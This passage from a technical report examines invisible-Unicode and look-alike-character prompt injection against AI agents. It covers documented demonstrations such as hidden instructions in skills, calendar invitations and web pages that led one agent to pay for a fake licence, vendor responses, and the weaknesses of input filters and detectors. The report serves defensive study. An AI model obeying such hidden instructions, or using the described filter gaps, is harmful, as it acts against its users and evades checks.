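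Rehberger had turned on automatic approval of commands for this demonstration, so Claude Code ran the script without asking him. Hidden instructions in a skill also worked in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model, but he says that success depends heavily on the model. When he repeated the Claude Code demonstration on 10 February 2026, Claude Code consistently detected the invisible characters and refused. He could not tell whether Anthropic had added a lasting defence, and he found no such protection for skills in claude.ai, the company's chat product.

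A skill's short description is also a risk, because an agent loads it into the system prompt at the start, before anyone uses the skill. Rehberger triggered a tool through a description alone, though less reliably than through the main text.

He also scanned OpenAI's public collection of skills and another for the agent OpenClaw. He found invisible characters in ordinary emoji and in test files for security scanners, but no hidden instructions. Malicious skills were already common by then, so their makers apparently did not need invisible text.

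### Attacks found in use

The clearest large-scale use of tag characters was against email filters. Microsoft found phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away money or passwords) with these invisible characters inside important words, as Kochavi and Wolstencroft (2026) describe in *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion*. The recipient sees a normal word such as "funding", but a filter searching for it receives the word split up by the hidden characters.

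Microsoft's detection rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (2026). This sixtyfold jump looks more like one or a few mass mailings than many attackers adopting the method independently. The figures count messages that matched the rule, so they don't show how many got past a filter or deceived anyone.

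Knostic, a security company, describes GlassWorm, malicious software that used invisible characters to hide its code from scanners. The security firm Koi discovered it in October 2025, and it affected at least 35,800 installations. The hidden text was code for a computer to run, not instructions for a model. Knostic also lists the "Rules File Backdoor" among real campaigns. This attack hides prompts in the files that guide how GitHub Copilot and Cursor write code, but Pillar Security disclosed it in February 2025 as a possible method, not as an attack with known victims.

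Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two real attack campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler in 2026, that hid instructions to AI agents in web pages. The attackers used page styling to move text off the screen, or put it in data about the page that browsers don't display. They did not use invisible Unicode characters. One page, disguised as software documentation, contained instructions to pay for a fake licence key. When Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, the agent made the payment with four of them.

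On a web page, ordinary text hidden by styling has an advantage over tag characters, because every model can read it and filters for unusual characters don't detect it. Invisible characters are more useful where an attacker can't control the styling, such as in a calendar title or a GitHub issue.

### Why confusable letters are missing

None of these reports contains a confirmed case in which confusable letters or mixed scripts misled a deployed language model. The closest is Zscaler's second campaign, which used a web address resembling that of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency. The report mentions no letters from another script, and imitation addresses often rely on ordinary misspellings. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference to the real one, but no model did so when it had the real site for comparison.

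Confusable letters, such as Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, are less useful for prompt injection than invisible characters because a person can still read an instruction that contains them. They could help an attacker get a visible request past a filter, but invisible characters can also do this, as they did in the phishing emails, without the risk that a letter looks slightly wrong in the recipient's font.

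Confusable letters may also be underreported. When they make a model misread a word, the error looks like an ordinary mistake, which few people would report as a security flaw. Tag characters are rare in normal text, so a company can search millions of messages for them with a simple rule. A similar search for mixed scripts would return a lot of harmless multilingual text that someone would have to sort through to find an attack.

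### Product demonstrations and laboratory rates

A successful demonstration proves that hidden text could cause a particular action in a particular product on the day of the test. It doesn't show how often an attack would succeed, because researchers publish their successes and rarely say how many attempts they needed. It also doesn't show that the attack still works, as the Copilot and Claude Code cases illustrate.

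The demonstrations still seem hard to reconcile with the experiments by Graves, in which models without hints or tools followed at most 1.1 per cent of hidden instructions. Selection could explain part of the gap, because a researcher can retry until an attempt works. If each attempt has a 1.1 per cent chance of success, 63 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. With a code tool, the highest rate without hints was 11 per cent, and six attempts are enough. But Rehberger writes that recent Gemini models follow hidden text "quite reliably". If he is right, selection alone can't explain the gap.

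Hints explain some of the other successes. Amazon Q and Amp received a short visible hint, and Gemini needed a full explanation to read the emoji. These cases fit Graves's laboratory finding that compliance rose sharply with hints. Hints don't explain the Jules and calendar invitation cases, where the visible text gave no clue that anything was hidden.

The choice of models probably matters more. Graves tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic but not Gemini, which produced both of these unprompted successes. Aiersilan and colleagues tested Gemini without hints, and it followed the hidden text in every trial. Claude's results are harder to explain. Sonnet 3.7 apparently followed hidden text in Windsurf without a visible hint, but the newer Claude models that Graves tested almost never did so without help.

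Most of the product demonstrations also lacked the conflict between hidden and visible requests found in Graves's trivia test. Jules, for example, could write both the comment and the extra function. This difference may explain the results for Claude. But a conflict does not always stop a model from following hidden text. In a FireTail test, the visible prompt asked for five random words, but Gemini printed only the company's name, as the hidden text instructed.

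None of the product reports includes the test needed to separate these explanations. This would involve sending the same hidden text to one model many times through its API and many times through a finished product, then repeating both with the instruction in visible letters.

### Who should remove the characters

Vendors have responded very differently to what is largely the same problem.

| Vendor | Report | Response |
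|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, January 2024 | removes tag characters for all its models, according to Rehberger |
| Google | Gemini models, February 2024 | accepted the report as a valid bug |
| Google | Jules, May 2025 | no fix that Rehberger could find by 15 August 2025 |
| Google | Gemini and calendar invitations, September 2025 | took no action |
| Sourcegraph | Amp, June 2025 | fixed it quickly, apparently by cleaning the input |
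| Amazon | Amazon Q, July 2025 | reported it fixed by 8 August, without a public advisory |
| Windsurf | Cascade, May 2025 | stopped replying, then promised fixes after Rehberger began publishing |

Google took no action on the calendar report on the grounds that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning the deception of a person, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* also reports that Google treats it as a matter for users. The argument has some merit, since anyone who can send an invitation can also put visible lies in it, but a person can check a visible lie, and the user in FireTail's test could not see the text that Gemini used. The argument is even weaker for Jules, which ran the hidden instructions itself. Google had also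 accepted the underlying behaviour as a bug the year before.

Anthropic rejected a report about Claude because it was "unable to identify any security impact", according to a reply quoted by CSO. Rehberger concluded that responsibility then falls on the developers who build products on Claude. The impact does depend on the tools a developer adds, since a chatbot that only prints a strange sentence does little damage. But leaving responsibility with developers means each must discover the problem separately, and Amazon had missed it despite having far more resources than most.

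A fix by the model's maker protects all the products built on that model. It also affects the few products that need tag characters, which are used in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. A developer knows whether a product needs these flags and can choose to remove the characters or display them to the user.

The same dispute has arisen over fonts. Paz's *Poisoned Typeface* describes a web page that the security company LayerX built with a custom font. The font displayed the letters of a harmless story as different text, so visitors saw instructions that would give an attacker control of their computer, while AI assistants received the story. In December 2025, eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, told users who asked that the page was safe. All the vendors except Microsoft replied that the problem was outside the scope of their model security. Removing invisible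 characters would not have helped, because the attack did not depend on them.

Anthropic's products have since become more cautious, as the refusals by Claude Code and later Claude Opus 5 show. The Gemini models that Aiersilan and colleagues tested in August 2026 still followed hidden text, two and a half years after Rehberger first reported the problem to Google.

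## Detectors for model inputs and how well they work

A detector for altered text can be a few lines of code that look for certain characters, or a second language model that rewrites the whole prompt. Simple character checks are exact but cover only a few kinds of character. Methods that need more computation cover more kinds but make mistakes, so their value depends on their error rates. Few of these rates were measured on prompts, and most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as repairing phishing emails or telling machine-written text from human text.

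### Flagging, cleaning, blocking and showing

A program that finds suspicious characters can respond in four ways. Flagging records the finding and leaves the text unchanged. Cleaning removes or replaces the characters and passes on the rest. Blocking rejects the whole prompt. Showing makes the characters visible to a person, for example by printing their code points.

The harm from a mistake depends on how the system responds to suspicious input. Wrongly flagging a prompt only adds a line to a log, but blocking it stops someone from using the product. Faulty cleaning may be worse than either, because it changes a user's question without the user's knowledge.

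Cleaning can also help an attacker. If a program turns a disguised harmful request back into plain letters, the main model can read it more easily. A safety classifier therefore has to check the cleaned text as well.

### Where the check belongs

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both the raw text and its normalised form, and logging every character that normalisation drops or changes.

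1. Save the input exactly as it arrived.
2. Scan the saved copy and record any unusual code points.
3. Decode and clean a second copy.
4. Scan the result again.
5. Give this same result to the safety classifier and the main model.

If a system cleaned its input before the first scan, an email full of hidden tag characters would look ordinary in the log, and nobody would learn of the attack.

Step 5 prevents two kinds of mismatch. If a program removes hidden characters only from the classifier's copy, the classifier never receives an instruction that the main model may follow. The classifier may also miss a request that the main model receives in plain English if the program replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones only in the main model's copy. The two models may still process identical text differently if their tokenizers differ, so *Unvalidated Trust* also recommends testing whether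 both handle invisible and confusable characters in the same way.

The second scan is necessary because decoding can produce new characters. Web pages and links often contain codes that stand for other characters, and a scan for Cyrillic letters will miss a letter that is still coded. The input scanner described in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on purchases by AI agents, detects Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, three zero-width characters, full-width letters and characters written as HTML codes. It misses instructions written in URL codes unless another program decodes them first.

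That list records only whether the scanner detects each kind of input, not how often. The paper also describes a test for false alarms on 50 artificial texts, including product descriptions, policies and passages in Spanish, French, German and Hebrew. Even if the scanner flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 6 per cent.

### Code-point rules

The detector that requires the least computation compares each character with a list of forbidden code points. A correct program flags every listed character and nothing else, so there is no need to measure its detection rate by experiment. The hard parts are choosing the list and writing the program correctly.

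*Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, guidance from Amazon Web Services on the 128 code points of the tag block, shows how a simple filter can fail. It starts with a Java function, of a kind often recommended online, that goes through the text once and removes tag characters. Java stores each tag character as two halves, called surrogates. If a complete tag character sits between the two halves of another, removing it joins those halves into a new tag character. The function has already passed that point, so the new character reaches the model.

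AWS's replacement also removes stray halves and repeats the process until the text stops changing. Either step alone would close this gap in Java. AWS also removes stray halves in Python, because many models can reassemble them.

The printed code still needs checking. The new Java function tests for unpaired surrogates using only the last 16 bits of each code point, so it also deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters for which those bits fall in the surrogate range. The Python function won't run as printed because it contains a Java-style comment.

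As an alternative to cleaning, AWS suggests two "denied topics" in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service that screens prompts and responses. The topics can detect or block a prompt but can't clean it. Each is defined by a written description and five sample phrases rather than an exact code-point rule. The second topic's phrases are meant to represent tag characters as surrogates, but they represent variation selectors instead. AWS gives no error rates and tells customers to check for false alarms on their own traffic.

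Removing every tag character turns a few regional flags into plain black flags. A narrower rule could keep valid flag sequences, which start with a black flag and end with a cancel tag, and remove all other tag characters. Some scripts and emoji need individual zero-width characters, so Graves recommends removing only suspicious sequences of them. Graves also suggests flagging an agent's attempts to run code that decodes Unicode, which would catch some hidden messages the input filter missed.

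### The enclawed cleaner

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a security-focused version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. This version cleans text from outside sources, such as messages, documents and tool results, in five steps.

1. Replace ASCII control characters, except the tab, with Unicode's visible replacement character.
2. Remove nine bidirectional controls.
3. Remove five zero-width characters.
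4. Mark lines that begin with a speaker label, such as "user" and a colon, as quoted content.
5. Insert a zero-width character before any line of three backticks, so that the text can't close a code block around it.

The first step removes control characters and leaves visible marks in their place. A separate function flags suspicious text without changing it, including phrases in capitals that tell a model to ignore its instructions.

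The cleaner has no step for tag characters, variation selectors or confusable letters, so it would leave in the kind of hidden text that Jules and Amp followed. Step 2 also misses the three direction marks.

The steps can interfere with each other. As Metere describes it, the first step replaces ASCII control characters, which include line breaks. Steps 4 and 5 look for the beginnings of lines, so they would then work only at the start of the text, unless the program makes an exception for line breaks that the description leaves out. Step 5 adds a zero-width character after step 3 has removed such characters, so a scan of the cleaned text could flag the one that step 5 added.

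The whole framework passes 261 unit tests and 95 simulated attacks, most of which concern other functions. Such tests check that the code does what its author intended, but they don't measure what share of real attacks it stops or what share of harmless messages it damages.

### Comparing text before and after normalisation

A program can apply NFKC to a copy of the prompt and flag any difference from the original. This check takes very little computing and finds styled letters without needing a list of them. It misses Cyrillic look-alikes, zero-width spaces and reversed English, because NFKC leaves all three unchanged.

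*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) confirms that NFKC normalisation did not counter look-alikes in a test of a detector of machine-written text. When 20 per cent of the characters were replaced with look-alikes, 41 per cent of the texts evaded the detector, with or without NFKC applied first.

Cleaning works much better when each kind of change has its own repair. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) combines removing zero-width characters, replacing look-alikes from a table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC. After an attack that inserted zero-width characters, this restored 97 per cent of documents exactly. With the inserted characters, a statistical detector that measures how predictable text is wrongly labelled 98.5 per cent of human texts as machine-written. After cleaning, it mislabelled only 1.0 per cent.

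The other 3 per cent of documents differed from their originals only because NFKC had changed characters that were already there. A comparison method that flagged every NFKC change would therefore have had a false-positive rate of about 3 per cent on the untouched originals. The rate would be far higher for Chinese, because NFKC also changes the full-width comma used in ordinary Chinese text.

### Checking one word at a time

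A word-by-word check flags a word that mixes scripts, or one that has the same skeleton as a protected word but different characters. Both tests are fast, and the rules in Unicode's standard determine what each can find.

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) recommends the mixed-script check as part of a larger defence, but these detectors' error rates on prompts are unclear. Published tests on mixed-script prompts labelled as harmless or hostile are hard to find, although one may exist. The 140 identifiers that paultendo collected are names, and a prompt contains many more words that could trigger a false alarm.

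How well a fixed table of look-alike characters works for cleaning text depends on which changes the text contains. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, cleaning texts with look-alikes restored detection of machine-written text to between 86 and 104 per cent of its level on clean text. On altered texts from another benchmark, DetectRL, detection recovered only to between 16 and 91 per cent. Those texts also had some words swapped, which a table of letters cannot undo.

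### Characters per token

Disguised English usually splits into shorter tokens than ordinary English. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) therefore flags a prompt if its number of characters divided by its number of tokens is below a threshold. The product has to tokenize the text anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

In one example, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.79 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places in the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.09 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token.

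They collected about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each one in five ways, including reversal. For each tokenizer, they chose the threshold that best separated ordinary from disguised prompts, then measured accuracy on what seem to be the same prompts. They report no false-positive rates, but we can estimate them from the accuracy figures. Accuracy was identical for the four disguises other than reversal, which suggests that the detector missed almost none of these and that nearly all the errors were false alarms. The estimates in the last two columns rely on this inference and on the equal numbers of ordinary and reversed prompts.

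| Tokenizer | Accuracy on reversed and ordinary text | Estimated false-positive rate | Estimated share of reversed prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 99.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 99.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 99.1% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

These are very good results for such a simple test, and the best available for reversed text. Choosing a single number using 120,000 prompts leaves little room for overfitting. A bigger concern is that real traffic probably contains more program code, web addresses and foreign-language text than these datasets, and all of these tend to lower the ratio.

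Ordinary prompts in some languages, such as Chinese and Arabic, overlap with disguised English. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a single Chinese character into several tokens. They decode each token separately and add up the lengths of the decoded pieces. For English, the total equals the length of the prompt. For the three-character Chinese greeting 你好吗, the tokenizer produces six tokens, and the total is at least twice the greeting's length. A program can use this to recognise and exempt such languages, but it then has no check for disguised Chinese or Arabic. It should also decide separately for each stretch of text whether to exempt it, since a few foreign characters could raise the total for a whole English prompt.

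They tested neither confusable nor zero-width characters. One altered letter that split a word of the 613-character passage into three tokens would lower the average only from 4.79 to 4.72 characters per token. Heavy noise is easier to detect. The variation selectors in the experiments by Zhuo and colleagues could turn a five-letter word into ten characters and 25 tokens, or 0.4 characters per token.

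To find a short disguised passage in a longer prompt, Zychlinski and Kainan apply the test to every run of five tokens. They give one example and no error rates. A 500-token prompt has 496 such runs, and an unusual name or product code in any of them could cause a false alarm.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave the tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

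exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/50 would have a perplexity of 50. Disguised text should have a higher perplexity than ordinary text because similar text is rare in the model's training data.

Measuring perplexity requires a language model, so it takes more computation than counting tokens, and it seems to work less well. Zychlinski and Kainan measured it with three small models and found that ordinary and disguised prompts overlapped. The overlap probably arises partly because some disguises are very repetitive. For example, a model can predict much of a text written in binary digits after a few tokens. Adding the number of characters per token separated the ordinary prompts from the disguised ones.

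Perplexity is also unreliable across languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) reports that two perplexity-based detectors of machine-written text largely failed on Chinese, Arabic, Greek and Cyrillic text, and on Latin-script languages with many accents, such as Czech. Their tokenizers break such text into small pieces, which makes the probabilities less stable.

Luminol-AIDetect compares the perplexity of a text with that of a shuffled copy. Across 18 languages, it missed 8.7 per cent of machine-written texts on average and raised almost no false alarms. This suggests that comparing a text with a changed copy can reduce the effect of differences between languages. Comparing a prompt with its reversed copy works on the same principle.

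### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of ordinary and altered text, so it can find patterns that nobody has written down as a rule. But it may fail on alterations missing from its training data. BanglaShield, for example, found that training on Bangla script hardly helped with romanised text.

Cleaning a detector's training texts can make it more vulnerable to altered text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of machine-written text with a cleaning program that replaces look-alike characters, simplifies punctuation, removes accents and all Unicode format characters, and collapses extra spaces. An earlier version cleaned both the training texts and the texts to be classified, which removed the altered examples the classifier could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only at the time of use, so the classifier has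 been trained on some altered letters if the cleaning program misses one.

A classifier also needs a threshold, and even an otherwise accurate classifier may have no threshold that works well for certain text. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, a detector set to the usual threshold of 0.5 found 98.5 per cent of machine-written texts but also flagged 76.3 per cent of scientific abstracts written by people. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false alarms, but the detector then found only 1.2 per cent of machine-written texts. It had apparently learned to recognise formal writing. A prompt detector trained mostly on ordinary English could make a similar mistake with multilingual text.

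### Rendering the text and reading it back

A program can draw the prompt as an image, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compare the result with the stored text. In the image, a Cyrillic а looks like a Latin a, most invisible characters disappear, and words inside a direction override appear in displayed rather than stored order. One comparison can therefore reveal several differences between what a person sees and what a model receives. It cannot reveal English that is both stored and displayed in reverse, because the image matches the stored text.

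OCR mistakes cause false alarms. If a program misread one character in a thousand, independently of the others, it would make at least one mistake in 63 per cent of ordinary 1,000-character prompts. Requiring the OCR output to match the prompt exactly is therefore impractical for long prompts, but ignoring small differences would miss a single altered letter. OCR may be more useful as a second check on the few words flagged by a test that needs less computation.

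Another option is to let the model work directly from the image. On the altered Chinese in *SinoGlyphBench*, this helped with look-alikes from other scripts but worsened results for characters split into parts. *MIXAR* (2026) tests language models designed to read text as pixels. With one letter in ten replaced by a look-alike, they kept 54 to 83 per cent of their accuracy on clean text, against 26 to 56 per cent for models with ordinary tokenizers. The test used only substitutes that looked like the original letters in its own fonts, which favours models that read images.

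In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) turned documents and tool results into images to defend against prompt injection, because they found that models follow instructions in an image less readily than the same instructions in text. They tested only visible instructions, but software that renders text and shows nothing for tag characters would presumably also remove instructions written in those characters.

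The protection varies greatly between models. Zhang and colleagues pooled the attacks found by two automated programs and seven human experts, and counted a task as compromised if any attack worked. On a set of banking tasks, images reduced the share of compromised tasks from 97.6 to 9.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3 to 31.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share fell only from 100 to 97.8 per cent.

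Replacing text with images also causes errors when the exact characters matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the success rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini fell by 9 and 10 percentage points respectively with images, because one misread character can ruin a correct change. Kimi-K2.6 did equally well with images and text. An image typically costs about ten times as much as the text it replaces, but much of an agent's prompt stays as text, so the total cost at most doubled.

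### Asking a model to restore the text

The most flexible method is to have a model rewrite the prompt in ordinary characters. A program can then compare the two versions, or send the restored one to a safety classifier. *BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of restoring altered English text, mostly using sentences from Bitcoin scam emails that people had reported to a public website. Scammers had altered 26,591 of these sentences, and the researchers used a program to alter many more ordinary sentences from the same emails.

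The table shows the percentage of words that were correct after restoration. Words without altered letters count too, so part of each score comes from text that needed no repair.

| Method | Altered by scammers | Altered by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Table of look-alikes | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| OCR on each character | 65.3 | 31.8 |
| Spelling checker | 89.1 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.7 | 50.3 |
| Trained character model | 99.8 | 95.3 |

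The table of look-alikes did badly because it lacked many of the characters. A fixed table can also match each character to only one letter, although the same character may stand for different letters in different words. OCR had trouble with accents, and it couldn't use the rest of the word because it read one character at a time.

The scores understate how well GPT-4o mini restored the text. A word counts as correct only if it is in the right position, so one missing word can make all the following words count as wrong. On a measure that ignores word order, GPT-4o mini beat the spelling checker by 89.7 to 87.3 per cent on the scammers' sentences and by 79.6 to 69.4 per cent on those a program had altered. However, it refused to restore about 13 per cent of the combined collection because of the content, which is a problem for a tool that screens hostile text. GPT-4o mini is an old model,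 and current ones would probably do better.

Wrong restorations can read naturally. A scammer's heavily altered sentence meant "I will delete everything I've got about you". GPT-4o mini turned it into "I will let you know about what you", which removed the threat. The trained character model once turned "brute" into "broke". It is therefore safer to use the restored text for inspection than to replace the original with it.

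The trained model's scores depend on how closely the test resembles its training data. The model was normally trained on 60 per cent of the sentences. When trained on only 1 per cent, it still restored 97.0 per cent of words in the scammers' sentences, but only 53.2 per cent in those altered by a program. With 20 per cent, it restored 99.8 per cent of words in the scammers' sentences and 92.4 per cent in the program's. The scammers mostly replaced vowels, and their emails probably repeated each other, so a few hundred examples were enough. The program used a wider range of characters, many of which were missing from the smallest training sample. A new kind of scam could also lower the 99.8 per cent score, even if a person found it no harder to read.

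Lee and colleagues measured how well altered text could be restored, not how well it could be detected. A program can use a restorer as a detector by flagging any text the restorer changes. The false-positive rate then depends on how often the restorer changes ordinary text, such as names, slang or quotations in another language.

### Five harmless inputs

The table compares the methods on five harmless English prompts. The first contains "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter. The second is the sentence "The Russian word for house is дом." The third is entirely in mathematical bold letters, the fourth has a zero-width space inside one word, and the fifth is entirely reversed. The entries in the first four rows follow from the rules. Most of the others are estimates, and only the characters-per-token result for reversed English was measured directly.

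| Method | One Cyrillic letter | Bilingual sentence | Styled letters | Zero-width space | Reversed English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-point list | passes | passes | passes | flags | passes |
| NFKC comparison | passes | passes | flags | passes | passes |
| Mixed-script check of each word | flags | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Skeletons of protected words | flags | passes | flags | flags | passes |
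| Characters per token | probably passes | probably passes | probably flags | probably passes | flags |
| Perplexity | probably passes | uncertain | uncertain | probably passes | uncertain |
| Trained classifier | depends on training | depends on training | depends on training | depends on training | depends on training |
| Rendering and OCR | probably flags | passes if OCR knows both scripts | probably flags | probably flags | passes |
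| Restoration by a model | probably flags | may flag | probably flags | probably flags | depends on the model |

The skeleton row assumes that the altered word is on the list of protected words and that the program removes invisible characters first.

No single method flags the four altered prompts and reliably passes the bilingual one. The code-point list, NFKC comparison, mixed-script check and characters-per-token test can do both when combined, and they need little enough computation to run on every prompt. They still miss an English word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. Detecting such a word requires a skeleton comparison, OCR or restoration, which a product could run only on prompts that contain a Cyrillic word in otherwise English text.

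All five prompts are harmless, so blocking any of them would be a mistake. The checks detect unusual writing but can't determine why someone used it. In most of these cases, it is better to flag or show the characters, then use a safety classifier to assess the request itself.

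## False alarms on ordinary text

Most people who send a chatbot unusual characters aren't hiding anything. A Korean writer adds a Korean ending to an English word, a chemist needs a Greek letter, and someone in the Caucasus has a keyboard that lacks a letter of their language. Rules about characters still flag many of their messages, and because a rule treats the same text the same way every time, the false alarms keep affecting the same people.

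### Words that mix scripts for good reason

Tests for mixed scripts often don't flag code-mixed text. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, call code-mixing the norm for millions of people on social media and messaging services. Much of the research they survey covers South Asian languages mixed with English and written entirely in Latin letters, so the text contains only one script. When code-mixed text does use more than one script, the change usually falls between words, so a test that checks each word separately doesn't flag it.

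A check for words that mix scripts can raise false alarms when a language attaches particles or prepositions to foreign words. Korean puts particles directly after the noun, so "API" as the object of a sentence becomes API를, and ordinary technical writing in Korean often mixes scripts within words. Hebrew attaches short prepositions to the front of a word, and in informal writing the letter for "on" can stand directly before "WhatsApp". Russian normally uses a hyphen, as in USB-кабель ("USB cable"), which passes the check if the program splits words at hyphens.

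Scientific writing mixes Latin and Greek letters in terms such as the protein TNFα, the unit kΩ and the product hν in the formula for a photon's energy. Advertising also mixes scripts, and the Unicode Consortium lists Teχ, HλLF-LIFE, Ωmega and Toys-Я-Us among names that need its most permissive mixing rule.

Some languages lack a convenient keyboard. Avar and Chechen, spoken in the Caucasus, use the Cyrillic letter palochka (Ӏ), a plain vertical stroke that many keyboards don't have, so people often type a Latin capital I or the digit 1 instead. When the Avar word for "language", мацӀ, is typed with a Latin I, it becomes a Cyrillic word containing one Latin look-alike, which is the pattern that detectors of disguised words are designed to flag. Ossetian writers often use the Latin æ in place of an identical-looking Cyrillic letter that is very common in Ossetian.

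The table shows the results of two versions of the script test on single words. The relaxed version also accepts Latin next to any widely used script except Cyrillic and Greek.

| Ordinary word | Mixed-script test | Relaxed test |
|---|---|---|
| Korean API를 | flags | passes |
| "WhatsApp" with a Hebrew preposition attached | flags | passes |
| TNFα | flags | flags |
| Teχ | flags | flags |
| Avar мацӀ typed with a Latin I | flags | flags |
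| Avar мацӀ typed with the digit 1 | passes | passes |

Relaxing the mixed-script test reduces false alarms for Korean and Hebrew writers, but not for scientists or Avar speakers. Loosening it further for these last two groups would also let through the usual lookalike-character substitutions.

Checking prompts against a list of allowed characters can cause even more false alarms. The standard's general profile leaves out scripts in limited use, such as Cherokee, so a program that applied it to prompts would flag every word written in the Cherokee script.

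### Invisible characters that carry meaning

Two invisible characters control how neighbouring letters connect. The zero-width non-joiner is used to keep them apart, and the zero-width joiner is used to give them a connected form. The Unicode Consortium gives three examples, each from a different language, of words that need one of these characters.

| Language | Word | Invisible character | Without it |
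|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | "a letter" (the kind one posts) | non-joiner, fifth of seven characters | "names" |
| Malayalam | "eyewitness" | non-joiner, fifth of eleven | two consonants merge, an incorrect spelling |
| Sinhala | "Sri Lanka" | joiner, third of ten | the first syllable takes an unacceptable form |

The Persian case is the worst for a language model. A filter that deletes the non-joiner turns "I received a letter" into "I received names". The result consists of ordinary Persian letters, so the model or a later check is unlikely to detect the change. In the Malayalam and Sinhala examples, a reader can probably still recognise the word, but a tokenizer may split it differently because the damaged spelling is less common in the training text.

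These characters are also far more common in some languages than in others. In Persian, most present-tense verbs have a non-joiner after the prefix, so a paragraph will usually contain at least one, whereas almost any non-joiner in English prose is out of place. The Unicode Consortium calls these characters quite rare in practice, but it is discussing the work involved in checking identifiers.

The standard therefore suggests a rule based on the surrounding characters. The rule allows a non-joiner between letters that would otherwise connect, as in the Persian word, or after the sign that links two consonants, as in the Malayalam word. It allows a joiner after the same sign if no vowel sign follows, as in "Sri Lanka". English letters don't connect in this sense and have no linking sign, so a joiner inside an English word always fails. A long run of them fails in any language, which matters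 because the zero-width messages in Graves's experiments used eight invisible characters for each hidden letter.

The rule is too permissive for Tamil, which needs a joining character in only one specific case. Most of the Tamil sequences it permits look the same with or without that character. Khmer puts no spaces between words and often uses a third character, the zero-width space, to show where a line may break. The rule does not cover the zero-width space, so a filter would need another exception for it.

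Emoji need exceptions too. A family emoji consists of separate person emoji connected by joiners, and removing the joiners leaves a row of individuals. The rainbow flag consists of a white flag, a variation selector, a joiner and a rainbow. Removing the selector and joiner leaves a white flag followed by a rainbow, which changes the meaning of the message.

### What browsers flagged

Browsers have long applied rules like these to domain names, and their engineers argued about the results in public. When a browser flags a name as suspicious, it usually displays the name in punycode, an encoding that uses only ASCII characters. The site still opens, but the Austrian railway's address öbb.at, for example, becomes the unreadable xn--bb-eka.at.

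Until 2012, Firefox displayed domain names in non-Latin scripts only under top-level domains whose registries had applied to Mozilla and had adequate rules against imitation. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, this protected users well and worked the same way on every computer, but it made such names useless in many top-level domains, sometimes only because the registry had never applied. Mozilla then added a test of the scripts used in a name, so that legitimate names could be displayed even if their registry had not applied.

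Chrome followed a few years later. Google engineer Jungshik Shin tested its new rules on nearly all the non-Latin names in several top-level domains. The table shows the counts he reported, under the name jungshik, in *Implement a new IDN display policy*, along with a later check.

| Names tested | Number | Shown in punycode | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | about 1,000,000 | about 2,200 | 0.2% |
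| .com, additional names under the 2017 check | about 1,000,000 | about 2,800 | 0.3% |
| .xyz | 200,000 | 48 | 0.02% |
| .jp | 25,000 | 3 | 0.01% |
| .рф (Russia) | about 860,000 | 0 | 0% |

These are counts of flagged names, and nobody recorded how many were harmless, so they set an upper limit on false alarms. Even if all 2,200 names in the first row were harmless, the rules would have affected only about one owner in 450.

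Script-mixing accounted for few of the flagged .com names, while about 94 per cent contained a character outside the approved list. In *Consider using ICU's uspoof API in isLabelSafe implementation*, Shin, posting as jshin1987, reported that the check for mixed-script look-alikes had found about a dozen .com names written in Katakana except for one Hiragana letter that looks like a Katakana one. Some 25 others combined Latin letters or Chinese characters with a Japanese lengthening mark or dot. The Hiragana letter could easily be an honest typing mistake, and the Japanese mark or dot could be a matter of style.

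Shin switched off one of the standard's tests, the whole-script check, because it performed so badly. The check flags words that have a look-alike in another script. It would have blocked *bücher* ("books" in German), *färgbolaget* ("the paint company" in Swedish) and рф, Russia's own top-level domain, because their letters all have listed look-alikes in other scripts. The Unicode Consortium warns about this check and also expects its test for mixed-script look-alikes to flag a large number of legitimate strings.

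### The argument over all-Cyrillic names

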